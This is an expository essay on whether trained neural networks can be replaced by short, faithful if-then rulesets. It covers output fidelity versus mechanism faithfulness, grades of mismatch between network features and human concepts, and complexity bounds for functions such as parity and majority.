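# Can a neural network be described by a short, faithful set of rules when its internal features match no human concept?

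## The question, and what rules, atoms and faithfulness mean

Rule extraction methods replace a trained neural network with a list of if-then rules that give the same answers, or nearly the same. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result, called its activation, to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which store everything the network has learned, but a table of several thousand weights is of little use to a doctor or an engineer who wants to know why the network gave a particular answer. A rule is easier to check. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, give a typical one: if the first and fifth attributes hold and the second does not, then the class is 1.

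Every such rule has to test something, usually a statement that people already have words for. Ordinary training does not push a network's internal features to match those words. Thrun observed in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* that when a network spreads its information over many units, the individual units typically do not represent "clear, logical entities". He doubted that compact rules for arbitrary networks would ever be available. Whether he was right depends largely on what "compact" means and what the rules are supposed to describe.

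### Terms

Suppose a network sorts toys into "keep" and "discard".

- An *atom* is a yes/no statement that a rule may test, such as "the colour is red".
- A *vocabulary* is the set of atoms that the rules may use: say "the colour is red", "the shape is round" and "the toy is large".
- A *ruleset* is a finite list of if-then rules over a vocabulary: "if red and round, keep; if large, keep; otherwise discard".
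- The *size* of a ruleset is the number of times atoms occur in its conditions, including the conditions that define any atom added to the vocabulary. The ruleset just given has size 3.
- *Output fidelity* is the share of inputs, under a stated distribution, on which the ruleset and the network give the same answer. Agreement on 940 of 1,000 toys drawn at random from a warehouse is a fidelity of 94% for that warehouse.
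- *Mechanism faithfulness* means that the steps of the ruleset correspond to steps inside the network, so that changing one predicts the effect of changing the other. If the ruleset first settles whether the toy is red, some internal quantity should play the same part, and overwriting it should change the answer as the ruleset predicts.
- A *feature* is a quantity that the network computes internally and uses later. Researchers often take it to be a direction in the activations, which is to say a weighted sum over many units, for instance a sum over forty units that rises when the toy is red.

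The measures of size and fidelity are close to those Craven and Shavlik used for decision trees in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They measured fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network agree, and size as the number of symbols in the tree's tests.

### Why definitions have to count

Size would be useless as a measure if it didn't count the definitions of added atoms. Let N be the atom "the network would keep this toy". The ruleset "if N, keep; otherwise discard" has perfect fidelity to any network and contains only one atom. It seems short only because its size leaves out the definition of N, which has to specify when the network keeps a toy.

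Added atoms also appear in ordinary practice. The SUBSET algorithm, described in Towell and Shavlik (1993), *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, creates a new predicate Z for the combinations of inputs that switch a unit off, writes separate rules to define Z, and then uses "not Z" in the rule for the unit. Counting only that last rule would miss much of the text. An added atom can still shorten the description, because its definition counts once however many rules use it. If ten rules all test "red and round", writing out the pair each time takes 20 atom occurrences, while using a new atom for it takes 12 (two in the definition and ten in the rules).

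The size of a rule set also depends on which forms of rule are allowed. Towell and Shavlik show four rules that can be replaced by one, "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E} then A". This reduces the number of atom occurrences from 12 to 4, counting an "m of n" test as n symbols, as Craven and Shavlik do. So the sizes of two rule sets are comparable only when their rules have the same form.

An explanation can have high fidelity without being short. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) scores explanations by how well one can predict from them, and acknowledges that a method that spread its predictive content over forty features would score well but be useless to a practitioner.

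### Two questions that often run together

The output question is whether a short ruleset reproduces the network's answers, and the mechanism question is whether it describes how the network reaches them. Much of the literature treats an answer to the first as an answer to the second. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) made explicit the field's unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If that were true, it would be enough to measure fidelity, which is how closely the ruleset's answers match the network's.

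A rule can closely match a model's outputs without using the same features, and the familiar examples involve correlated inputs. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) discusses models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in her datasets, so a rule that tests race could mimic such a model fairly well while misdescribing what it computes. *How do I fool you?* (2019) shows that when attributes are correlated, an explanation can reach perfect fidelity using entirely different features from the network's. More varied inputs would expose the mismatch in these cases. For example, the race rule's fidelity would drop on people whose race and criminal history do not follow the usual correlation.

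A second kind of counterexample holds even when the rules are tested on every possible input. The three toy attributes, red, round and large, are each coded as 0 or 1, which gives eight possible toys. Suppose a network has a hidden layer of eight units with a smooth S-shaped activation curve and random weights that stay frozen. One unit might apply the curve to 0.8·red − 1.3·round + 0.4·large + 0.2, a quantity nobody has a word for. The activations form a table H with a row for each toy and a column for each unit. If the random weights and biases are drawn from a continuous distribution, H is invertible with probability one, so there are output weights v that solve Hv = r, where r is 1 for the red toys and 0 for the others. Once the output layer is trained to those weights, the network identifies red toys without error. The ruleset "if red, yes; otherwise no" then has size 1 and 100% fidelity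 on all eight inputs, but it doesn't describe any of the hidden units.

Rudin argues that an explanation cannot have perfect fidelity, since it would then equal the original model, and the original would be interpretable. This confuses matching a model with being the same model. The frozen layer shows the difference, because its rule matches the network everywhere but is not the network. Rudin's practical conclusion that anyone who has the rule can discard the network holds up better.

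The usual way to test whether a ruleset matches a network's mechanism is the interchange intervention, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves an internal quantity, then runs it on a second input, replaces the same quantity with the saved value, and records the output. The researcher then makes the matching swap in the ruleset. The share of swaps on which the two outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, which Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes as a graded measure of faithfulness. At 100%, the ruleset is an exact abstraction of the network at the level of detail that the swaps cover.

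That last condition matters for the frozen layer. If we copy one unit's activation from a run on a green toy into a run on a red toy, the output shifts by that unit's output weight times the difference in activation. The one-line ruleset has no step corresponding to that unit, so it can't predict the effect of the swap. The direction of the output weights v in the hidden layer does match the atom "red" exactly, and a swap along it changes the answer as the rule predicts. A researcher who tested only that direction would report perfect faithfulness, but the direction only encodes the network's answer, and how the random units make that answer available would remain unexplained. A ruleset that covered all eight units would need to define the eight values each unit takes, using three atoms per value. Written out without simplification, that takes 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 atom occurrences, not counting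 the rules that combine the values into an answer.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) frame the general point as a choice of level. At the lowest level, we already know every weight and activation, but knowing them doesn't help us understand the network. The highest level is only the function from inputs to outputs. Mechanism faithfulness concerns the levels in between, and a claim of it should name the level. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the network loses something.

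The frozen layer is a demonstration, not a model of trained networks. The guarantee above needs as many units as there are inputs, and reading off one attribute is a very easy task. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the middle layers of small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, at random values. When they trained only the output layer, accuracy was 0.4% on unseen sums in modular addition and 92.3% on judging whether brackets balance, the best result of four tasks. When they also trained the input encodings, accuracy reached 100% on all four tasks, and the encodings learned for modular addition formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks. So when a task needs real computation, learning may create structure inside the network that a random layer with a trained output would lack.

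### Four grades of mismatch

"The feature matches no human concept" covers several situations with very different consequences for a ruleset. Four grades separate them.

1. The feature equals an atom. A unit is active exactly when the toy is red.
2. The feature has a short definition. The random unit above, counted as "on" when its sum is positive, is on for every toy that is not round, and for round toys only if they are red and large. That is a definition of size 3, for a quantity that has no name.
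3. The feature has only a long definition. Suppose the toys have twenty attributes and a unit is on for 5,000 arbitrary combinations that the network has memorised. Listing them takes 100,000 atom occurrences, and an arbitrary list offers little pattern by which to shorten it.
4. The feature is not describable. Two toys are both red, round and large, but one is smooth and the other woven, and the feature differs between them. No ruleset over those three atoms can express it at any length.

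A feature f is describable when a(x) = a(x′) implies f(x) = f(x′), where a(x) is the list of atom values for input x. With n atoms there are at most 2ⁿ such lists, so every describable yes/no feature has a definition of size at most n·2ⁿ. The border between grades 2 and 3 therefore depends on how long a definition a reader will accept. A grade 4 feature can't be defined at any length without new atoms.

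Grade 4 also limits fidelity if the network's answer, and not just some internal feature, varies among inputs with the same atom values. A ruleset must give all those inputs the same answer, so it does best by giving the network's most common one. For example, if the network outputs "discard" for woven toys and "keep" for smooth ones, and half the large red balls are woven, no ruleset over the three atoms can match the network on more than 50% of large red balls. A grade 4 feature whose effect cancels out before the output doesn't reduce fidelity and matters only for mechanism.

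Grade 4 cannot occur when the atoms are the network's own inputs, as in the frozen-layer example, because two inputs with the same atom values are the same input. It can occur with images and text, where people's words are coarser than pixels or word sequences, and with continuous measurements. In Thrun's main experiment, for example, the rules tested ranges of a robot arm's joint angles to tell safe positions from unsafe ones, and 10,000 rules covered 84.4% of the possible positions. The boundary between safe and unsafe is curved, so, as Thrun notes, finitely many such rules will never cover the whole space. If the vocabulary includes every possible threshold on every angle, it is infinite, and the network's answer is describable but has no finite definition. With any fixed, finite list of thresholds, some safe position shares all its atom values with an unsafe one, so the case is grade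 4.

### Where rule extraction came from

El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first rule-extraction method to 1988. Their review of 89 papers shows many methods in the 1990s, a decline, and new interest as deep networks spread. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) worried that trained networks would never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Their *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* gave the field its categories, sorting methods by how much each uses the network's internal structure.

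Decompositional methods use the weights to write rules for each hidden and output unit, then chain the rules together. Towell and Shavlik give a small example in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*. A unit Z has a threshold of 10.9, three incoming links with weights near 6.1, from A, C and F, and four links with weights near 1.1. Two large links pass the threshold (12.2), but one large link and all four small ones do not (10.5). The small links therefore never matter, and the unit becomes "if 2 of {A, C, F} then Z". This approach tries to answer the mechanism question, but it assumes that units are either fully on or fully off and that training does not change what they mean. According to Towell and Shavlik, almost every method of their day made both assumptions. They could make the second because they had built their networks from rules, so the units had names before training.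 They say that randomly configured networks violate the assumptions.

Pedagogical methods query the network without examining its internals. Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN grows a decision tree from the network's answers, using the network to label invented examples wherever there is too little data to choose the tree's next test. Because TREPAN needs only these answers, it works on any classifier, but its trees can describe only what the network outputs, not how it computes those outputs.

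*Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) describes mixed methods, which Andrews and his co-authors called eclectic, as using knowledge of the network's architecture or weights to help a rule learner. El Mekkaoui and colleagues say the resulting rules still map inputs directly to outputs, so using the weights does not by itself make a ruleset an account of mechanism.

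### What each kind of evidence can settle

A proof can settle the output question for a whole class of networks by showing that a ruleset of a certain size exists or that none does. It doesn't show whether the networks that training produces belong to that class. Experiments on small classifiers with known input attributes partly address this, because with ten or twenty yes/no attributes a program can check every input and measure fidelity exactly. Testing whether rules match a network's mechanism requires a network whose internal computation is already understood, so that the rules can be compared with it. So far, such networks mostly perform tasks on the scale of modular addition.

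Nobody has such an answer key for a large language model, but researchers can observe whether its features stay the same from one analysis to the next and how well rules over those features predict its behaviour. These include features found with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. A short ruleset may exist even if a search doesn't find one.

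Studies with people can measure a difficulty that the size of a description does not capture. An atom that people learn from examples has no written definition whose length can be counted, and only an experiment can show whether they then apply it correctly. Such studies cannot establish faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who could judge whether an explanation matches the network would already understand the network. If a model built to be readable performs well, it shows that a network with a known vocabulary can do the task. It does not show whether a network trained in the ordinary way also has a short description.

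## Theory: how the choice of atoms sets the size of a ruleset

For some functions, one can calculate the size of the smallest ruleset without looking at any network. The result holds for every network that computes the function, whatever its internal features are. Each of the three functions below can be described with a single atom in a suitable vocabulary. Without that atom, one of them needs dozens of rules and the other two need hundreds of thousands.

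The comparison is fair only if the form of the rules stays fixed. Here, a ruleset is *flat* if its rules test only the original attributes, every rule concludes "yes", and any input that no rule covers gets "no". Logicians call this disjunctive normal form, or DNF.

### At least ten of twenty

Suppose a network receives twenty yes/no attributes and outputs "yes" when at least ten of them hold. A flat ruleset for it needs a separate rule for every set of ten attributes. Take an input on which exactly ten attributes hold. Some rule must cover it, and that rule must test all ten. If it left one out, it would still fire when that attribute failed and only nine held, where the correct output is "no". A rule that tests these ten attributes cannot cover an input with a different ten. The ruleset therefore has C(20,10) = 184,756 rules and a size of 1,847,560 atom occurrences. Blais and Tan (2013),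 in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, credit Quine with the general result that majority needs the most flat rules among functions where an extra attribute can never turn a "yes" into a "no".

Now let the ruleset use invented predicates of the form "at least j of the first i attributes hold". Two short rules define each of them from earlier ones:

- at least j of the first i hold if at least j of the first i − 1 hold;
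- at least j of the first i hold if at least j − 1 of the first i − 1 hold and attribute i holds.

With i up to 20 and j up to 10, that makes at most 400 rules. Many are unnecessary because they cover counts that are impossible, such as five of the first three, or too low to reach ten, such as one of the first fifteen. Removing them leaves 210 rules with 309 atom occurrences, including definitions, or about one six-thousandth of the flat size. If the vocabulary already has a counting test, one rule is enough, and its size is 20 if an "m of n" test counts as n symbols.

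A SAT solver takes a list of clauses, each stating that at least one of several things is true, and searches for truth values that satisfy them all. Engineers who prepare problems for these solvers make the same trade, adding variables to shorten the list. A clause can constrain an added variable without defining it, so clause counts are not rule counts, but they behave similarly. Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux (2026) report in *Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints* that an encoding by Sinz expresses "at most k of n" in 7n − 3⌊log n⌋ − 6 clauses with 2n − 2 added variables, whatever k is. "At least ten of twenty hold" is the same statement as "at most ten of twenty fail", so it takes 122 clauses and 38 added variables.

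Some of the predicates that shorten a ruleset the most have no meaning outside the encoding. Suppose the task is to detect when more than one of 100 attributes holds. Writing a rule for every pair takes 4,950 rules. A shorter way is to arrange the attributes in a ten-by-ten grid and invent a predicate for each row and column, such as "row 3 contains an attribute that holds". Krapivin and his co-authors trace this method to Chen and, earlier, to Adleman. More than one attribute holds exactly when at least two rows or two columns contain one that does. Defining the predicates takes 200 rules and comparing them takes 90, for a total of 290. A person can follow the argument for the grid as a whole, but the arrangement is arbitrary, so row 3 could contain any ten attributes, and no single row corresponds to a concept anyone had before. Chen conjectured that his version used the fewest clauses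 possible. Krapivin and colleagues refuted this with an arrangement that has more kinds of line than just rows and columns. They also proved that, for n of 8 or more, any encoding of "at most one of n" needs at least 2n + √(n+1) − 2 clauses, which is 209 for 100 attributes.

Accepting some error also shortens the list. In *Approximation by DNF*, O'Donnell and Wimmer (2007) proved that for any fixed error rate between 0 and one half, 2^O(√n) flat rules are enough for majority when all inputs are equally likely. Computing majority exactly takes a number of rules that grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ. The O hides a constant, so the theorem gives no figure for twenty attributes, but one can be calculated directly. A ruleset of 60 random rules, each of the form "if these five attributes hold, yes", has a size of only 300 and on average agrees with "at least ten of twenty" on about 81% of the 1,048,576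 possible inputs. With 800 random rules of seven attributes, agreement rises to about 88%. (Always answering "yes" already scores 59%.) The approximation is worst at the threshold, and most of the remaining errors fall on inputs where nine or ten attributes hold.

### Parity

The parity function outputs "yes" when an odd number of attributes hold. With twenty attributes, every flat rule has to test all of them, because changing any one changes the right answer. Each rule covers a single input, and half of the 2²⁰ inputs have an odd number of attributes that hold, so parity needs 2¹⁹ = 524,288 rules and over ten million atom occurrences. Blais and Tan credit Lupanov with this result and with showing that parity is the worst case, since no function of n attributes needs more than 2ⁿ⁻¹ flat rules.

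Parity becomes easy to express with a predicate for each i meaning "an odd number of the first i attributes hold". The predicate for i is true if the one for i − 1 is true and attribute i fails, or if the one for i − 1 is false and attribute i holds. These two rules per step give about 40 rules in total.

An intermediate option is to invent a single predicate, "an odd number of the first ten attributes hold". Defining it takes 512 rules, and combining it with the other ten attributes takes another 1,024. The table shows how the total number of rules changes as more predicates split the attributes into smaller blocks.

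| Invented predicates | Rules | Atom occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 524,288 | 10,485,760 |
| 1 | 1,536 | 16,384 |
| 3 | 112 | 656 |
| 9 | 38 | 112 |
| 18 | 38 | 76 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from the first few predicates. In *CNF Encodings of Parity*, Emdin, Kulikov and colleagues (2022) proved that splitting into equal blocks gives close to the fewest possible clauses. With s added variables, equal blocks give at most 4(s+1)·2^(n/(s+1)) clauses, and any encoding needs at least about ((s+1)/n)·2^(n/(s+1)). An encoding always needs at least 3n − 9 clauses, no matter how many variables are added.

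The running parity also shows that a short ruleset may reveal little about how a network works. The order of the attributes was arbitrary. Each order gives a different chain of intermediate predicates, except that swapping the first two attributes leaves the chain unchanged, so there are 20!/2 chains, more than 10¹⁸. Each chain gives a ruleset with 38 rules and 100% output fidelity. A network that computes parity might compute the predicates of one chain, or combine the attributes in pairs and then combine the results in pairs until one is left, or do something else, and its outputs would be the same in every case.

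These predicates also complicate the grades of mismatch, because whether a definition counts as long depends on what the reader has already learned. If the rules may test only the original attributes, defining the parity of the first nineteen attributes takes 262,144 rules, which puts it in grade 3. Once the parity of the first eighteen is in the vocabulary, the definition takes two rules and the parity of the first nineteen belongs in grade 2.

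Tolerating error helps less here than it did with majority. One approximation splits the twenty attributes into two halves and outputs "yes" if either half contains an odd number that hold. If the total is odd, exactly one half is odd, so the rule never misses a "yes". It is wrong only when both halves are odd, which happens for a quarter of the inputs. This takes 1,024 rules, each testing ten attributes, for a fidelity of 75% (always answering "no" would score 50%). Blais and Tan generalised this method to reach an error rate of ε with 2^((1−2ε)n) rules, so 90% fidelity on twenty attributes takes 65,536 rules of sixteen attributes each. They also proved that any approximation with an error rate of at most ε must contain a rule with at least (1−2ε)n attributes. They showed that almost every function of n attributes needs on the order of 2ⁿ/n rules even for an approximate flat ruleset, so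 this function is exponentially easier to approximate than most, although it is the hardest to describe exactly.

Invented predicates cannot shorten every function as much as they shorten parity. In *The CNF Encoding Complexity of Boolean Functions*, Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux (2026) proved that, up to a constant factor, every function of n attributes can be encoded in √(2ⁿ) clauses if variables are added, and that some functions need that many. The square root is a large saving, but the growth is still exponential. Counting clauses also somewhat overstates the saving, because the clauses in these encodings can be very wide and counting atom occurrences would give a higher total.

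### Explaining one answer and explaining all of them

When a network decides by majority, each individual decision is easy to justify. In the example above, ten attributes that hold are enough to explain any "yes", and eleven that fail are enough to explain any "no". For parity, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) point out in *Interpretable DNFs* that changing one attribute always flips the answer, but a sufficient reason for the answer has to mention all of them.

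If every answer, "yes" or "no", has a sufficient reason of at most k attributes, then the classifier has an exact flat ruleset of at most kᵏ rules, however many attributes it receives. For k = 3 that is at most 27 rules, short enough to read. For k = 11, as in the majority example, the bound is about 285 billion, too large to be useful. The bound cannot be lowered, because for every k some classifier needs all kᵏ rules. Short reasons for individual answers therefore guarantee a short ruleset only when k is very small.

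The choice between rules and trees also matters. Rules of k attributes each are enough to describe a majority vote over 2k − 1 attributes, but Cooper and colleagues note that any decision tree for it must have a depth of at least 2k − 1. If the attributes tested along a path alternately hold and fail, the path cannot end until it has tested all of them.

### A slanted boundary

In the remaining example, a network receives two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and outputs "yes" when x > y. If "x > y" is an atom, the ruleset has size 1. If the rules may instead only compare a single number with a fixed threshold, as in "x > 0.04" or "y < 0.06", they can describe only regions with horizontal and vertical edges. They then have to approximate the diagonal boundary x = y with a staircase.

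A staircase can approximate the diagonal if we divide the x-axis into m equal columns and place each step at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of its column. The staircase differs from the diagonal by two small triangles per column, each with two sides of length 1/(2m) and so an area of 1/(8m²). If inputs are spread evenly over the square, the total error is 2m × 1/(8m²) = 1/(4m). Getting the error down to 1% therefore takes 25 steps, or 25 rules with two thresholds each, such as "if x > 0.04 and y < 0.06, yes".

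Twenty-five rules are still readable, but the number grows quickly with the number of attributes that the boundary depends on. If the network outputs "yes" when the last of d numbers is below the average of the others, which for d = 2 is the same function as before, a staircase needs a step for each cell of a grid over the other d − 1 numbers. With 1% error, the construction takes 289 steps for three numbers, 2,744 for four and about 134 million for ten. Halving the error doubles the steps for two numbers and multiplies them by about 500 for ten. Attributes that the boundary doesn't depend on add no steps, even if the network receives a thousand of them.

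The 99% fidelity also depends on where the inputs fall. If the inputs are a million pairs spaced evenly along the diagonal, with one member of each pair just below it and the other just above, fidelity drops to about 50%, as bad as guessing. The 25-step ruleset contains 49 thresholds, and each can separate at most one pair. Both members of an unseparated pair get the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. Adding steps doesn't prevent this, because one can always add more pairs, closer together. But the same 25 rules make no errors on any distribution where x and y always differ by more than 0.02.

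### Three cases and nothing between them

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, turned this kind of observation into a general theorem. They start with a target c, which is any yes/no function of the inputs, and a base class H, which is a set of yes/no tests. H plays the part of the vocabulary and may be infinite. They ask how deep a decision tree has to be to approximate c if every test in the tree comes from H. Their definitions are these:

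- c is *approximable* by H if, for every distribution of inputs and every ε > 0, some finite tree disagrees with c with probability at most ε.
- c is *interpretable* by H if a single function f(ε) bounds the depth needed: for every distribution, a tree of depth f(ε) achieves error ε once ε is small enough. How small may depend on the distribution.
- c is *uniformly interpretable* if the bound f(ε) holds for every distribution and every ε.

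The VC dimension of H is the size of the largest set of inputs that the tests in H can divide in every possible way. It is finite for thresholds on a fixed list of attributes and for halfspaces, the regions on one side of a line or plane. Bressan and colleagues proved that when it is finite, exactly one of three things is true of any c. Either c is not approximable, or it is approximable but no function f bounds the depth, or a constant depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy. Under this condition, there is no c for which the best bound on depth grows with, say, the logarithm of 1/ε. Without the condition, the third case weakens to a depth that grows at most logarithmically in 1/ε, and whether that depth can exceed a constant is an open question.

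Their main illustration is the unit ball. If every test in H measures position along the same single axis, no tree can approximate the ball, because points that share that coordinate get the same answer whether they lie inside or outside. This is a geometric example of grade 4. If H contains all halfspaces, trees can approximate the ball as closely as one likes under any fixed distribution. But as the inputs concentrate nearer the surface, the tree has to cut the surface into smaller flat pieces, so no single depth is enough for every distribution. If no inputs fall within a gap of width μ around the ball, however, the surface of some polytope (a solid with finitely many flat faces) fits inside the gap and separates the ball from the inputs beyond it. The number of faces depends only on μ and the dimension, so a constant depth is enough. The staircase is similar. With thresholds as tests,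 "x > y" is approximable but not interpretable, and a gap of 0.02 on either side of the diagonal makes it uniformly interpretable.

### Why a weak guarantee is enough

The proof uses an idea from boosting, a technique for combining many poor classifiers into a good one. Let γ be a small advantage over guessing, such as 0.1. If c is approximable, there are two cases. In the first, every depth d has a distribution on which no tree of depth d gets its error below ½ − γ. The pairs along the diagonal give such distributions when the atoms are thresholds. These distributions can be mixed, with the n-th given weight 2⁻ⁿ. For any proposed bound f, a suitable mixture contains a component that needs a deeper tree than f allows, so no bound works.

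Otherwise some depth d is enough to beat guessing by γ on every distribution. We can then set up a game in which one player picks an input and the other picks a tree of depth d to classify it correctly. For every distribution of inputs, some tree is right with probability at least ½ + γ, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem there is a way to pick trees at random that is right with at least roughly that probability on every input. A majority vote among enough randomly chosen trees will therefore be right on every input. The finite VC dimension guarantees that a fixed number r of trees is enough, however many inputs there are. We can turn the vote into one tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, a copy of the third to each leaf of the result, and so on, then labeling the final leaves by majority. The resulting tree has depth r·d.

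That argument covers any finite set of inputs. For an arbitrary distribution, the proof uses a finite sample that represents it to within ε for all trees of depth r·d. Such a sample exists, again because the VC dimension is finite. Higher accuracy, meaning a smaller ε, requires a larger sample but not a deeper tree. The tree may still change with ε, and in one of the paper's examples no single tree works for every level of accuracy.

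An algebraic version of the theorem characterizes the targets in each case. Let Alg(H) be everything one can build from tests in H with finitely many uses of "and", "or" and "not", and let σ(H) also allow countably infinite combinations. The closure of a class C, written clos(C), adds every function that single members of C can approximate arbitrarily well under every distribution. A target is approximable exactly when it belongs to clos(σ(H)). For H of finite VC dimension, it is uniformly interpretable exactly when, for some fixed depth d, it belongs to the closure of the trees of depth d. If there are only countably many inputs, these conditions reduce to membership in σ(H) and Alg(clos(H)), respectively. A target in the middle case can then be built from countably many tests, but not from any finite combination of tests or their limits.

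### What a constant depth leaves open

For networks with finitely many possible inputs, the theorem's middle case never arises. If the atoms separate all inputs, as they do when they are the network's own yes/no attributes, a tree that tests all n atoms makes no errors. The target is then uniformly interpretable, with a constant of at most n. If two inputs share all their atom values but get different answers, every tree gives them the same answer, so it is wrong half the time under a distribution that puts half its weight on each. The target is then not approximable. The theorem therefore only distinguishes grade 4 from the rest, which the definition of a describable feature already did. It doesn't separate grade 2 from grade 3, the distinction that matters most to a person who has to read the rules.

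Parity of twenty attributes, for example, counts as uniformly interpretable at depth 20, although a tree that deep can have over a million leaves. The depth bound from boosting can be much larger. In the version of the theorem without the VC condition, the depth is at most d/(2γ²) × ln(1/(2ε)). If single tests (d = 1) beat guessing by γ = 0.1 on every distribution, the bound for 1% error (ε = 0.01) is 196, and a full tree of that depth has 2¹⁹⁶ leaves.

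The theorem covers not only depth but any measure of complexity in which negating a description adds at most 1 and joining two descriptions gives a complexity of at most the sum of theirs plus 1. The number of atom occurrences, less one, satisfies this for formulas that may nest "and", "or" and "not". The size of flat rulesets does not, because negating a flat ruleset can make it vastly larger. For example, Cooper and colleagues show that negating a set of ten rules, each with ten attributes and none in common, requires 10¹⁰ rules, one for every way of picking an attribute from each rule to fail.

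Bressan and his co-authors set aside the question of how to find a good tree. Finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, but *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (Xu, Ghosh and Tan, 2026) notes that optimisation programs have recently made the search feasible in practice. The paper also works out how accurate the best tree with L leaves is when it is fitted to n examples. For numerical predictions from d attributes, the tree's error has two parts. The first is the error of the ideal L-leaf tree, and the second comes from sampling and grows in proportion to L·log(nd)/n. Someone extracting rules from a network can run it to label as many examples as they like, which shrinks the sampling part. More data does not reduce the first part, which depends on the network's function and the available splits.

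### Added predicates in logic

Logicians have studied added predicates since the 1950s, mostly in first-order logic, where formulas can also use "for every" and "there is". A theory defines a predicate P *implicitly* if any two structures that satisfy the theory and agree on the rest of the vocabulary also agree on P. It defines P *explicitly* if it implies that P is equivalent to a formula that uses only the rest of the vocabulary. Evert Beth proved in 1953 that in first-order logic every implicitly defined predicate also has an explicit definition. With finitely many yes/no atoms, every describable feature has a definition, at worst a long list, but Beth's theorem also covers infinite structures, where no such list is available. We can show that P has no definition by finding two structures that satisfy the theory and agree on the rest of the vocabulary but disagree on P. The woven and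 smooth toys that shared all their atom values were such a pair, and they mark grade 4.

A definition that exists may still be too long to use. Harvey Friedman showed in 1976 that in first-order logic, no computable function of the length of an implicit definition bounds the length of the explicit one. Grade 3 therefore has no upper limit that anyone could calculate in advance. With twenty attributes the gap is less extreme but still large. The running-parity rules determine the answer with 76 atom occurrences, while the explicit definition in flat form takes more than ten million.

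Added predicates can even make an infinite description finite. William Craig and Robert Vaught (1958) considered theories with infinitely many axioms in a finite vocabulary. They showed that if a computer program can list the axioms and the theory has only infinite models, then a finite set of axioms with additional predicates has exactly the same consequences in the old vocabulary. This goes further than finding a grade 2 definition for a grade 3 feature, because the additional predicates need not be determined by the old vocabulary, so some of them may be grade 4 features. The variables that SAT engineers add need not be determined by the original variables either.

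Parity is a small example of how an infinite list of rules can become finite. Flat rules for parity over strings of attributes form an infinite list, because each string length needs its own rules. Three rules with a running-parity predicate cover all lengths, provided they can refer to "the previous position". The same example shows a limit of Beth's theorem. On finite strings, the attributes fully determine the running parity, but no single first-order formula over the attributes and their order expresses it for every length. When only finite structures are considered, implicit definability therefore doesn't guarantee explicit definability, and a feature can be describable but have no finite definition. The same was true of the robot-arm boundary when every threshold was allowed as an atom.

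These theorems don't help anyone choose a predicate. That is the task of predicate invention in inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that searches for logical rules to fit given examples. Suppose a program is given facts about people's mothers and fathers and has to learn "grandparent". Without invention it needs four rules, one for each combination of mother and father, with eight atom occurrences in total. If it invents a predicate Q, true when one person is the mother or father of another, it needs two rules to define Q and one to define a grandparent as a Q of a Q, with only four atom occurrences in total. A person reading the result recognises Q as "parent", but the program had no such concept and kept Q because it made the rules shorter.

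Q was a grade 2 feature, and its tiny definition made it easy to find. Three yes/no atoms allow 256 different predicates and five allow more than four billion, so programs limit the search, usually to predicates defined by a few short rules. A search with that limit can find running parities if it builds them one at a time, each from the one before. It will miss any feature whose definition is long at every stage, and it cannot find a grade 4 feature unless someone adds examples or measurements that the old atoms do not contain.

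## Theory: limits that no choice of atoms removes

Invented predicates cut the ruleset for the parity of twenty attributes from over ten million atom occurrences to 76. No definitions, however clever, can do the same for every function a network computes, because there are far more functions than short descriptions.

### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The string "01" repeated a million times has two million characters, but a one-line loop prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits but fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than N − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. For a function f, the complexity K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f(x) from x.

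A yes/no function of twenty attributes is a table of 1,048,576 answers, so almost every such function has a complexity of about a million bits. This sets a minimum size for rulesets. A ruleset of size s can be written in about log₂(20 + s) + 3 bits per atom occurrence. The logarithmic term is for naming one of the twenty attributes or one of at most s invented predicates, and the other three bits mark negations, the ends of rules and the start of each new definition. A ruleset of size 50,000 therefore fits into about 930,000 bits, so almost every function of twenty attributes needs more than 50,000 atom occurrences, whatever predicates anyone invents. Parity and majority are rare exceptions, since a program of a few lines computes either for any number of attributes.

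An object's complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, depends on the programming language, but only to a limited extent. Solomonoff and Kolmogorov independently discovered the *invariance theorem*. Between any two universal languages (those in which one can write any program), an object's complexity differs by at most a constant c, which is the same for every object. This is because one can write an interpreter for each language in the other. Putting that interpreter in front of the other language's shortest program gives a program for the same object, so c is the length of the longer interpreter.

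The exponential gaps between vocabularies don't contradict this theorem, because flat rules are not a universal language. Flat rules provide no way to name an intermediate result and reuse it, so nobody can write an interpreter in them.

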